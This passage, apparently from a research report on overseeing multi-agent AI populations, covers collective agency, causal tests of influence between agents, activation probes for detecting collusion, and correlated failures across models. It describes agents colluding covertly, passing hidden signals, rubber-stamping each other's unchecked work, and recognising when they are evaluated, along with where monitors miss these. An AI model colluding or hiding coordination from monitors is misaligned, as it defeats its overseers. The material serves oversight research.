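For these changes the group is a collective agent, and it is non-trivial because its rate depends on the cost of an outage. But if the operator holds agent 3 at 40 while agents 2 and 4 keep copying agent 1, firm 1 still prefers 20 and the total is 100. The one-agent model cannot produce this result because its agent sets one rate for everybody. The definition permits this, because the intervention mapping may leave some changes untranslated. A group can therefore be a collective agent for only some interventions, so the overseer has to check that the mapping covers the change it is considering.

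### Agents with the same goal

Agents with a common goal do not always form a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give a counterexample with two agents, each of which chooses 0 or 1. Each receives a payoff of 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent in charge of both choices would pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents can also settle on 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The abstraction fails because the detailed two-agent model has two solutions and the simple single-agent model has only one.

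The database has the same problem. Suppose one firm owns all four agents and tells each to maximise the firm's total earnings.

| Agents that send 40 | Firm's total earnings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 |

A single planner would have exactly one agent send 40. But if all four agents send 40, any agent that drops to 20 on its own reduces the firm's earnings from 4 to 2. So the outage is still an equilibrium, even though every agent wants the same thing. An overseer who modelled the four as one rational agent would wrongly conclude that the outage could never happen.

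The answer also depends on what kind of rationality the agents have. Jørgensen and colleagues define first-mover rationality, under which each agent expects the others to adjust to its choice. In their example, both agents then choose 1, and the pair becomes a collective agent. In the database case, the agents would need a way to settle on the same plan as well as first-mover rationality, because four plans are equally good, one for each agent that could send 40.

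### The actor and the critic

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards. One common design, the actor-critic algorithm, has two parts. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor chooses an action. The critic's objective is to make accurate predictions, and the actor's is to choose the action with the highest predicted reward, so neither part has the reward itself as its objective.

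Suppose such a system recommends articles, and the reward is a click on the next link. A factual article leaves 20% of readers angry, and an outraged article leaves 70% angry. Angry readers click 90% of the time and calm readers 10% of the time. A well-trained critic predicts these rewards:

- factual article: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- outraged article: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The actor recommends the outraged article. If calm readers were the ones who clicked 90% of the time, the predictions would be 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor would recommend the factual article. Together, the two parts steer readers towards whichever mood produces more clicks.

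Kenton and colleagues drew a single-agent diagram as a possible coarser model of an actor-critic system, but did not show why it was correct. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is a valid abstraction. The critic's best prediction for an action is the true expected reward, so an actor that picks the action with the highest prediction also picks the one with the highest expected reward. This is true regardless of how actions lead to states and states lead to rewards. The critic can therefore be left out of the model, leaving one agent whose utility is the reward.

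An overseer who analysed each part alone would miss this goal. The critic is rewarded only for accuracy, and the actor only according to the critic's prediction, which does not depend on a particular reader's eventual mood. The usual graphical test for incentives, applied to either part, therefore suggests that it has no incentive to influence readers' moods. To detect the goal, the overseer would have to change how mood affects clicks, let the critic relearn, and see whether the recommendations change.

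Kenton and colleagues found a similar gap in a proposal for safer recommendation systems. Under the proposal, the system maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks. An earlier analysis concluded that this system would have no incentive to manipulate the user's opinions. But engineers commonly fit such models to past clicks. If people started to react differently to recommendations, the fitted model would change, and so would the system's recommendations. The system would then be adapting to how it influences people, and the diagram in the earlier analysis did not show whether this would happen.

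The one-agent model covers changes to the actions, states and rewards, but it has no variable for the critic. An overseer can use it to learn what the system pursues, but needs the detailed model to stop that pursuit by retraining or replacing the critic.

### Five countries as five agents

In the actor-critic case, the abstraction removes one of the parts. Jørgensen and colleagues also simulate a case in which it merges many agents into a few. Five countries have 1,000 citizens between them, and each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

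U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. Citizens thus gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the total. The interventions reduce individual citizens' a, as a tax or a campaign might.

The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form, with its own A, B and D. In equilibrium, each country's pollution is

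q = α/2 − δ·Q, where α = A/B and δ = D/B

Jørgensen and colleagues first estimated each country's δ from its reactions when only other countries' citizens had changed. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict all five α values from the changes to the citizens. The table gives the error summed over the countries and averaged over 500 new interventions. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels that hold without intervention.

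| Voting method | Error of the one-agent model | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments between them make honest reports their best choice, and the country adopts the level that maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. That sum has the same form as a single citizen's utility, so the one-agent model is exact and the remaining error comes from estimation. Under median voting, each country adopts the median vote. The one-agent model is then not guaranteed to be exact, but the error is still 89% below the baseline.

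Under the random dictator method, each country picks one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences. Citizens' values of a range from 0.35 to 0.65, while an intervention lowers a by at most 0.1, so the outcome depends more on the draw than on the intervention. Given the dictator, the country acts as a single agent, but its goal changes with each draw. The network receives only the intervention, and no predictor with only that information could predict the country's pollution much better than the baseline does.

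The simulation is a weaker test of agency than the low errors suggest. For any values of δ, any five pollution levels are an equilibrium if each country's α is set to 2(q + δ·Q). The network could choose every α freely, using changes to the citizens of all five countries. It could therefore have fitted any outcome that depended predictably on the interventions, whether or not the countries were pursuing goals. A more demanding test would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens, or fix one country's pollution and check whether the other four respond as predicted. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept that puts simplicity before realism.

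### When no collective agent can form

An overseer may want assurance that a group is not a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. First, every member follows a fixed rule, which stays the same whatever changes elsewhere in the system. Second, the simple model preserves every difference between the situations to which the group responds. Third, every setting of that model's mechanisms corresponds to some possible change in the detailed model. Because the members' rules never change, the group always responds in the same way to the same situation, whereas a non-trivial agent would sometimes respond differently.

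Four scripts that send 40 in busy hours and 20 in quiet ones satisfy the condition on members. Together they may bring the database down every day, but they would do the same if an outage cost nothing or ten times as much, so no goal explains the outages. The result therefore rules out a common goal, but the scripts can still cause harm together.

The condition on the simple model matters because a coarse description can make fixed rules look flexible. Suppose hours are quiet, busy or peak, and the scripts send 40 only at peak. If the overseer's model puts busy and peak hours into one category, the group will seem to send 40 in the same situation more often whenever peak hours become more common.

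This result gives little assurance about language-model agents. A language model that is no longer being trained arguably follows a fixed rule for turning the text it reads into actions. But that text includes every notice and message it receives, and a causal model that kept all those differences would no longer be simple. Firms also change their agents' instructions, which breaks the condition on members. In such cases the group may or may not be a collective agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues leave to future work a theory of when collective agents emerge.

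### Applying the test to real agents

The framework describes equilibria and does not cover the period in which agents are still learning. Jørgensen and colleagues note that learning agents can cycle through strategies without ever settling. Even a rationality relation that accepts nearly optimal behaviour may be too strict for the groups of language models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that did worse than any equilibrium. In the simulation, the researchers could compute the equilibrium after every intervention, but the operator of a live market would have to make each change and wait for the result, and could hardly try 1,000 changes.

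Behaviour also does not reveal a unique goal. In the voting model, doubling a country's A, B and D leaves its pollution unchanged, so an observer can recover only their ratios. Suppose exactly one agent sends 40 to the database in every busy hour. Four firms each pursuing their own earnings could produce this pattern, and so could one planner pursuing the total. Raising the capacity to 120 may not separate the two explanations, because both allow exactly two agents to send 40. Cutting the cost of an outage from 3 to 1.75 would separate them. Each self-interested firm would then earn more by sending 40 whatever the others did, so the total would rise to 160. The planner would keep the total at 100, where it earns 10, because it would earn only 9 with all four agents at 40. The operator might arrange this test by compensating the firms for part of their outage losses, if it knew what those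 losses were.

Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language-model agents only in an appendix, without experiments. They propose asking whether a group of such agents, each with its own prompt, context and objectives, acts like a single agent with a coherent goal. One application is AI debate, an oversight method in which two models argue against each other. Debate relies on the models being opponents, so it could fail if they formed a collective agent with some goal other than truthful argument. They also suggest looking for unintended goals in networks of agents that exchange messages, share a memory or merely act in the same environment. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports statistical tests of whether groups of language models act as integrated units, but a group that acts as a unit does not necessarily pursue a goal.

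Nobody has yet shown that the causal test works on deployed agents. For now, an overseer could use it most safely by testing for one suspected common goal in a copy of the system. The overseer would choose an intervention that should produce different behaviour depending on whether the agents share that goal or pursue separate ones.

### Group agents with beliefs and goals

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a different account of group agents in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) builds on it and gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent must represent how things are, represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on those goals based on its view of how things are. Firms, courts and states can meet these conditions, but the pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not. Joint action isn't enough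 to make a group an agent. When workers go on strike together, List still regards the individual workers as the agents.

Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent if the one-agent model predicts its behaviour. List treats successful prediction as good evidence that the three conditions hold, but holds that the conditions are what make the group an agent. The accounts could disagree about a market of buyers and sellers, which Jørgensen and colleagues mention as a group that we might intuitively treat as one agent even though its members have different objectives. If a one-agent model predicted the market well, they would call it a collective agent, while List would still ask where the market's beliefs and goals are.

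A group's beliefs can also differ from those of its members. Suppose three AI agents vote separately on whether an item is needed, whether the supplier is reliable and whether the price is fair, and buy the item if all three conditions pass. If each agent doubts a different condition, every condition passes by two votes to one and the group buys the item, although each agent would say no if an overseer asked whether it would buy the item itself. List draws on formal results showing that a group's view of a question is not, in general, a function of its members' views of that same question.

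Treating the group as an agent has a drawback in this example, because the members may vote strategically. An agent that wants to block the purchase can vote against a second condition even though it believes that condition is satisfied. The condition then fails by two votes to one, which blocks the purchase. The group now appears to believe, for example, that the supplier is unreliable, when two of its three members think the opposite. To predict such a change, the overseer has to look at the individual agents and their goals. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting avoids the problem by making honesty each voter's best choice, which is one reason the countries in the simulation were so easy to treat as agents.

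An overseer would look for different evidence under each account. On List and Pettit's account, it would look inside the group for a shared record of what the group takes to be true, a standing goal, and a procedure that turns the two into action. In a team of AI agents, these might be a common memory file, a task list and a program that assigns the work. A firm can search its own systems for them before the team has done anything. The behavioural account requires no access to the agents' internals, but the overseer must be able to change the agents' circumstances and observe the response. The operator of the database can do this by changing its capacity and limits, although it cannot read any of the four firms' instructions.

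## Finding out which agents influence which

So far, the arrows in the causal models of the four agents have been given. In practice, the operator has to find out whether one agent's behaviour changes another's. It can read the agents' messages, compare their actions, or change one agent in an experiment and watch how the others respond. Messages and actions are easier to collect than experimental results, but the operator can rarely tell from them whether one agent is following another or both are reacting to the same thing.

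### Two sellers and the same news

Suppose agents A and B sell similar goods on a marketplace, and each decides every day whether to raise its price. Both read the same market news, which is good on half of all days. A raises its price only on good days, and on all of them. B ignores A and raises its price on 80% of good days and 20% of bad ones. B therefore raises its price on 80% of the days when A does and on 20% of the days when A does not, so it seems to follow A.

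To test for influence, the operator sets A's price by tossing a coin. The coin is unrelated to the news, so the news is now good on half the days when A raises its price and on half the days when it does not. Either way, B raises its price on 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% of days.

| How often B raises its price | A decides for itself | A coin decides for A |
|---|---|---|
| on days when A raises its price | 80% | 50% |
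| on days when A does not | 20% | 50% |

A's price therefore has no influence on B's. If B had been copying A, the figures would have stayed at 80% and 20%. The news is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together although neither affects the other. The coin toss gives the right answer even if the operator doesn't know about the news.

An operator that has recorded the news can sometimes compare days with the same news instead of using the coin. That fails here because A raises its price on every good day, so there are no good days without a rise by A to compare. If A misread the news at random one day in ten, the logs would contain such days. B would then raise its price on 74% of the days when A did and 26% of the days when A did not, but on good days alone B would raise its price 80% of the time whether or not A did. The comparison is reliable only if the operator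 has recorded every common cause that matters.

With 50 coin-toss days of each kind, chance alone could shift the measured gap by about 20 points. That is precise enough to rule out a gap of 60 points, but reducing the error to five points takes about 800 days of each kind. Agents that change their prices every five minutes make that many decisions within a week. The operator would need more decisions than that, though, because those made minutes apart are not independent.

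A long experiment can also destroy the influence it is meant to measure. Suppose B watches A because A's price rises have reliably signaled good news. Once a coin toss sets A's price, the rises carry no information, and B may learn to ignore them. The operator would then find no influence where there used to be some. Tossing the coin only on a few scattered, unannounced days can reduce this risk.

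### Agents that share a model

Many firms build their agents on the same base model, the trained language model to which each firm adds its own instructions and tools. A shared model makes agents react alike to whatever they both see, including details that nobody intended as a signal, such as a round number in a market report. This confounds in a different way from shared news, because a model that is the same every day cannot by itself make two agents raise their prices on the same days. An update to the model, however, can change both agents' behaviour on the same day. Using different models may not remove the problem, since Kim and colleagues found that two models often made the same mistake.

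The coin toss still works as long as the operator randomises something that affects only A directly. If the operator randomised the version of a model that A and B share, both agents would change together, and A would seem to influence B.

### What messages show

A message log shows which agents messaged each other, and when. If agent A's message reached agent B only after B had acted, that message cannot have caused the action. If it arrived earlier, it could have influenced B, but B may have ignored it. Agents can also influence each other without messages, through prices or a shared file.

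*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) first defines collusion by three conditions: the agents communicate, they take harmful actions, and they would not have taken those actions without communicating. It then drops the third condition, because testing it means rerunning events without a message, which a monitor often cannot do. The weaker definition requires only that communication and harmful actions occur together. Under it, the four agents at the database could count as colluding if they exchanged messages before a busy hour, even if each would have sent 40 requests a second anyway.

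Rose and colleagues mention Granger causality as a stricter substitute, which requires that past messages improve the prediction of later actions. A common cause can also satisfy this test, because A may announce a price rise in response to news, and B may react to the same news a few minutes later.

An operator might also give the logs to a language model and ask it to draw the arrows. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues against this, because the answer may reflect associations in text or invented mechanisms instead of the data. Under its proposal, AI agents could inspect data and explain methods, but every causal claim would be based on data, stated assumptions and formal algorithms. That seems right for oversight, because a mistaken arrow could lead the operator to restrict the wrong firm.

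### What actions show

Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* looks for coordination using only the agents' actions. Groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, played a game in which each agent guessed a whole number and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses, did not know how many players there were, and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all the agents react alike, the sum tends to swing above and below the target. For example, with a target of 500, ten guesses of 60 overshoot by 100, and if every agent then drops to 40, the group undershoots by 100.

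Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the third, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

The analysis uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose we toss two coins and ask whether they match. One coin alone tells us nothing about the answer, but both together settle it. Information that only the combination provides is called synergy. Riedl divides the information that two agents' current guesses give about their next guesses into four parts:

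total = unique to agent i + unique to agent j + redundant + synergy

The redundant part is what either agent's guess would reveal alone. Another test asks whether the group's error predicts its own next value better than the separate agents do:

S = I(V now; V next) − [sum over agents k of I(X_k now; V next)]

Here V is the group's error, X_k is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information. A positive S indicates synergy, but a negative S does not rule it out, because the sum repeatedly counts information that several agents share. Riedl repeated the calculations on shuffled data to see what chance would produce.

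S was above its chance level in all three conditions when many groups were pooled. But only about 3.5% of single groups passed the usual 5% significance test, fewer than expected by chance. The evidence for synergy therefore comes from combining hundreds of groups. A marketplace operator has only one group, although it can watch that group for longer than these games lasted.

The instruction to think about others made a clearer difference. The guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only when the agents had this instruction. The third agent added almost nothing to the best pair. Riedl attributes this to the agents aligning with the common feedback instead of with particular partners. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Larger models from Meta, Google and Alibaba also showed synergy, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly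 failed to stop swinging back and forth.

Because groups were randomly assigned to conditions, the experiment shows that the instruction changed how the agents coordinated. It does not show which agent influenced which, and Riedl claims no causal direction beyond the order of events. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents the study as a test of whether a group is more than the sum of its parts, which is a separate question from influence. The two sellers' decisions share 0.28 bits of information whether both follow the news or B copies A.

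### What the models' internals show

Rose and colleagues look for collusion in the models' activations, the numbers a language model computes as it reads and writes. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that score each agent from its activations, to separate colluding agents from honest ones. They then combined the scores or activations of a whole group to decide whether any agent in it was colluding.

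The training data came from committees of four agents that debated and voted on a choice between two options in 50 scenarios, from medicine to military planning. In half of the runs, two members first met in a private channel and received instructions to steer the vote while hiding their cooperation. Rose and colleagues then tested the detectors, without retraining, on six other kinds of task, including code review, stock promotion and news writing. They also tested the detectors on a card game in which one agent passed hidden signals to another in ordinary conversation.

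The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen run with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each cell shows the worst and best results from five ways of combining the agents' data.

| Model | Six other kinds of task | Card game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
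| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (three kinds of task only) | 0.56 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

The card game results are impressive because a language model that read only the transcripts caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs, even after seeing examples from the probes' training data. But no method was best throughout, and an overseer has to choose one before knowing which will work. Rose and colleagues argue that no single test is likely to be best, because the right one depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signal is.

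With Llama and an alarm threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the best method caught only 38% of collusion on the six other kinds of task. If one group in a thousand colludes, this would produce 38 correct alarms and 999 false ones per 100,000 groups. In groups of eight agents, accuracy on these tasks fell further, with the best method scoring between 0.64 and 0.74, but collusion in the card game remained easy to detect.

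The probes also did poorly on collusion that nobody had asked for. In an environment designed by Shi and colleagues, two agents judged each other's work, but a software fault stopped them from sending enough of it to check. They approved it anyway in 229 of 480 rounds, and an agent mentioned the coordination in writing in only two. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached 0.73. Rose and colleagues do not know whether these agents colluded or just judged badly. The probes may also have learned to recognise agents under instructions to collude, which would explain the weak results here, although checks on the training data were meant to prevent this.

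A high score for A and B suggests that both are taking part in something, but not that A led B. To find out whether A led B, the operator still has to change what A does.

### Recognising agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues describe how to draw the whole diagram from experiments, including which variables are decisions and which are goals. To find out whether one variable affects another, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second changes. The experimenter does the same for mechanisms, the rules that produce the variables. The experimenter can recognise a decision because its rule adapts when the consequences of the action change.

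In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies in the right square 90% of the time and in the left square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. If it tries to go right, it finds the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse learns of this, it tries to go left.

Two further tests separate decisions from goals. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, the mouse stops adapting, so the choice is a decision made for its consequences. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it finds the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, but it still would if the cheese itself depended on its choice. The position is therefore only a means to the goal, which is the cheese.

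For the four agents at the database, the procedure can show whether agent 2's rate affects agent 1's. With the payoffs used earlier, agent 1's best rate is as follows.

| Agents 3 and 4 | Agent 2 sends 20 | Agent 2 sends 40 |
|---|---|---|
| both held at 20 | 40 | 20 |
| one held at 20, the other at 40 | 20 | 40 |
| both held at 40 | 40 | 40 |

When agent 2 raises its rate, agent 1 lowers its own rate, raises it or leaves it unchanged, depending on agents 3 and 4. An operator that ran the test only with agents 3 and 4 at a rate of 40 would wrongly conclude that agent 2 does not influence agent 1. The full procedure observes each agent under all eight combinations of the other three agents' rates, which takes 32 tests. With fifty agents, it would take about 28 million billion tests. Faster methods exist, but Kenton and colleagues note that they usually require stronger assumptions.

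The proof that the procedure finds the correct diagram relies on five assumptions:

- Each agent has at least one decision that affects its own goal, and no two agents share a goal.
- Every agent makes the best available choice in every situation, including after every change by the experimenter.
- When several rules are equally good, an agent always picks among them in the same order.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences.
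- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, and the agents can learn of the change.

The procedure merges agents that share a goal. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a person and a robot assistant with the same objective, which it identifies as one agent. It would also merge four agents that all maximise one firm's earnings, although they can be stuck in an outage that a single planner would avoid. The assumption about best choices conflicts with the experiments in which language models did worse than any equilibrium. An operator that cannot rewrite a firm's instructions cannot satisfy the last assumption. Under weaker conditions, the procedure can still find a decision if the experimenter can change the decision's consequences enough to alter the best choice, but it may then also mislabel other variables as decisions.

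The answer also depends on which variables the operator includes. If the operator leaves out the firms' profits, the procedure will label whatever leads directly to profit, such as the state of the service, as the goal. If a firm's real decision is the instruction it writes on Monday, but the operator records only request rates, the procedure will label the rates as decisions.

### Experiments on a population

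Simpler experiments can answer narrower questions. For example, the operator can delay messages by random amounts. Suppose B usually changes its price two minutes after a message from A arrives. If the operator holds a message back for ten minutes and B acts ten minutes later than usual, the message triggered the change, but if B acts at the usual time, something else did. The agents keep working during the test, but the method is of little use for slow decisions.

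The operator can also block the channel between A and B during randomly chosen hours. If B behaves differently in those hours, the channel matters, though B may be reacting to the lack of messages itself. If B behaves the same, either A has no influence on B or its influence reaches B by another route, perhaps through agent C. The operator should compare blocked hours with unblocked hours, rather than B with C in the same hour, because B and C may affect each other and the block could then change C's behavior too.

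The operator can test whether a shared model explains two agents' similar behaviour by moving one of them to a different model and leaving its instructions and data unchanged. The table shows what each explanation of the sellers' prices predicts.

| Why B's price moves with A's | A coin sets A's price | B sees A's price an hour late | B runs on a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the news | link disappears | no change | probably no change |
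| B copies A | link remains | B moves an hour later | probably no change |
| Their shared model reacts oddly to some common input | link disappears | no change | link weakens |

The coin toss and the change of model together separate all three explanations, which no single experiment can do. Changing the model can give misleading results if the new model is also worse at the job or less likely to copy, so the operator should try several models.

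Simulated populations allow far more experiments than live ones. The operator runs copies of the agents in a copy of the marketplace, where it can fix any agent's behaviour and repeat the same day a thousand times. Before the main study, Riedl ran 7,150 games to see how success depended on group size and on a setting that controls the randomness of the model's answers, which would be impractical in a live marketplace. But a simulation contains only the causes its builder included. If the builder forgets the news feed, the two sellers' prices will stop moving together, and the operator may wrongly conclude that something about the real marketplace links them. Language models also often detect when they are being evaluated, according to work by Needham and colleagues that Rose and colleagues cite. Simulations are therefore most useful for choosing which few experiments to run on the live population.

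### When the agents belong to different firms

A firm that owns every agent can run all of these experiments, but when several firms are involved, each can change only part of the system.

| Experiment | Shared marketplace | Open environment |
|---|---|---|
| Random prices or request rates | each firm, for its own agent | each firm, for its own agent |
| Delays and blocked channels | the operator, on channels it runs | each firm, for its own agent's messages |
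| Different models | each firm, for its own agent | each firm, for its own agent |
| Simulated population | if firms supply copies of their agents | only with guesses about other firms' agents |

Firm A can toss the coin for its own agent and watch B's public prices without anyone's permission. But firm A would also learn how far its rival will follow a price rise, which is what a firm needs to know for tacit collusion. If the two firms planned the experiment together, they would be agreeing on prices. It would be safer for the marketplace operator to draw the random numbers and keep the results.

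Probes are also harder to use because somebody has to read the activations of every agent in the group. Rose and colleagues point out that a firm can do this for agents it runs on open-weight models, and that a model provider can do it for its own models even if its customers cannot. A provider could therefore monitor several firms' agents if they all use its model. If the four agents at the database run on four different providers' models, no single party can compute the group's score. The providers could perhaps share one number per agent instead of the activations, but it is unclear whether those numbers would be comparable. Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and did not test mixed groups.

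The Cooperative AI Foundation cites work by Riedl and by Rose and colleagues as examples of detection research. It would like detection tools to protect privacy where possible.

### What missing records and hidden channels leave open

Suppose agent A's price influences agent C, C influences agent B, and the operator has no records of C. If the operator sets A's price by coin flip, B's price will respond, and the operator will correctly conclude that A influences B, but it cannot tell whether the influence is direct. It doesn't need to know this to predict what a cap on A's price would do to B, since the experiment measures the effect along all routes. It does need to know if it plans to block the channel between A and B, because the influence would continue through C.

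Hidden channels are harder to deal with because they can make a correct result misleading. Suppose A and B agreed, in an unrecorded conversation, to raise their prices every Friday. The operator later sets A's price by coin toss, and B keeps raising its price on Fridays. The experiment correctly shows that A's price has no influence on B's, even though the two sellers are colluding. Their agreement is a common cause of both prices, just as the news was, so the coin toss gives the same result in both cases.

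The operator could check whether sellers that never had contact with A or B also raise their prices on Fridays, as they might if demand is higher then. If those sellers don't, an agreement becomes more likely, but B may have a separate reason for raising its prices. Probes might help detect an agreement if the agents made it themselves and still represent it internally when they act on it. If people at the two firms made the agreement and only told each agent to charge more on Fridays, the agents would have no information about it for probes to find, and the evidence would be in the firms' instructions and correspondence.

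## Measuring the state of an agent population

An operator can measure an agent population as a whole even if it cannot find out which agents influence which. It can measure five quantities that a test of a single agent would not reveal: total load, concentration on one model or provider, correlation between agents' failures, connectedness, and the agents' speed relative to human response.

Some of the law on systemic risk still applies to single models. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this threshold can miss small systems built into critical infrastructure. They place systemic risk at four levels: one model that many firms have adopted, several models that fail together,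 a model built into a large platform, and a model built into an institution such as the police. Regulators cannot tell from the computing used in training how many firms use a model or what they have connected it to.

| Quantity | Data needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Total load | requests, orders or messages per second | the operator of the shared service |
| Concentration | the model, provider, prompts and tools behind each agent | each firm; a model provider knows its own customers |
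| Correlation of failures | results of many agents on the same tasks | each firm for live work; anyone with access to the models for tests |
| Connectedness | who can message whom or shares tools and passwords, and how often faults pass on | the platform for its own channels; the firms for the rest |
| Relative speed | times of agents' actions and of human interventions | the operator for actions; each firm for its staff |

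### Load and concentration

Total load is the easiest to measure, because the operator can count every request, including those from agents it doesn't know about. But averaging over too long a period can hide an overload. If the four agents at the database send 160 requests a second during five busy hours and 80 during the other nineteen, the daily average is about 97, which is below the capacity of 100 even though the service is down for five hours a day.

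Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. Applied to the models that agents run on, the index is 0.25 for four agents on four different models (4 × 0.25²) and 1 for four agents on one model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, propose an index over shared models, prompts and tools, based on a register that lists these for every agent. An operator would need a separate index for each component, because four agents on different models score 0.25 for models but 1 for data if they all read the same price feed.

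Names in a register can also mislead, because models with different names may make nearly the same errors. Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that on one test set, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

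Firms can end up with the same model even when each chooses sensibly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces this argument to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

### Agents that fail together

If 100 agents each fail 1% of the time, the expected number of failures is one regardless of how the failures are related, but the chance that many agents fail together depends almost entirely on that relationship.

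| | Independent failures | One fault shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one agent fails | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that ten or more fail at once | about 8 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |

The 1% is an assumption, and the other figures follow from it. Independence has a drawback, since somebody has to deal with at least one failure 63% of the time instead of 1%. But if the population can absorb nine failures but not ten, independence makes a disaster more than 100,000 times less likely.

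Real populations lie between these extremes. One way to place them is the effective number of independent agents, which Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, calculate as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two agents. With ρ = 0.7, ten agents count as 1.4 independent ones, and so do a thousand, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. In their simulated prediction markets, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40, while a single agent scored 70%.

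An overseer worried about all the agents failing together has to count those failures directly, because correlations between pairs of agents are not enough to predict how often they happen. Suppose three agents each fail half the time, and any two of them fail together a quarter of the time. If the agents are independent, all three fail together one time in eight. But the same figures would result if there were four equally likely outcomes: each of the three agents failing alone, and all three failing together. Then all three fail together one time in four. The figures would also be the same if the four equally likely outcomes were no failure and a failure of each possible pair, in which case the three never all fail together.

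### Error correlation in current models

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted shared failures among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and small open models. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. With 17 cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a faulty answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Still, the predictions erred in the dangerous direction by making joint failure look rarer than it was, and Chen found that this error grows with the number of models.

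*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reports the broadest recent comparison of pairs of models. Tieman and Markou ran 38 models on ten sets of test questions, five times per question. For each of the 703 pairs, they took the combinations of answers in which at least one model was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They rescaled this rate so that 0 is the rate expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, and the average was about 0.14. Their estimate of chance allows for wrong answers that are common across models, so the figure leaves out part of the shared error that matters to an overseer of a whole population.

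Tieman and Markou also looked for ways to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They used a compression program to detect shared patterns in the models' ordinary prose. The pairs with the most shared patterns scored 0.167 and those with the fewest scored 0.086, whereas similarity of meaning made almost no difference. The test only requires querying the models, so an overseer without access to their internals can run it. But it is unknown whether choosing dissimilar models would make a group of agents safer.

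Other studies define correlation differently, so their figures cannot be compared with 0.14. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Part of any such correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

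Using different models helps somewhat. Begin and colleagues, who tested only small open models, found an error correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. At those correlations, ten agents are equivalent to 1.4 and 2.2 independent agents, respectively. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also reports that programs written by the same model are especially likely to fail on the same inputs.

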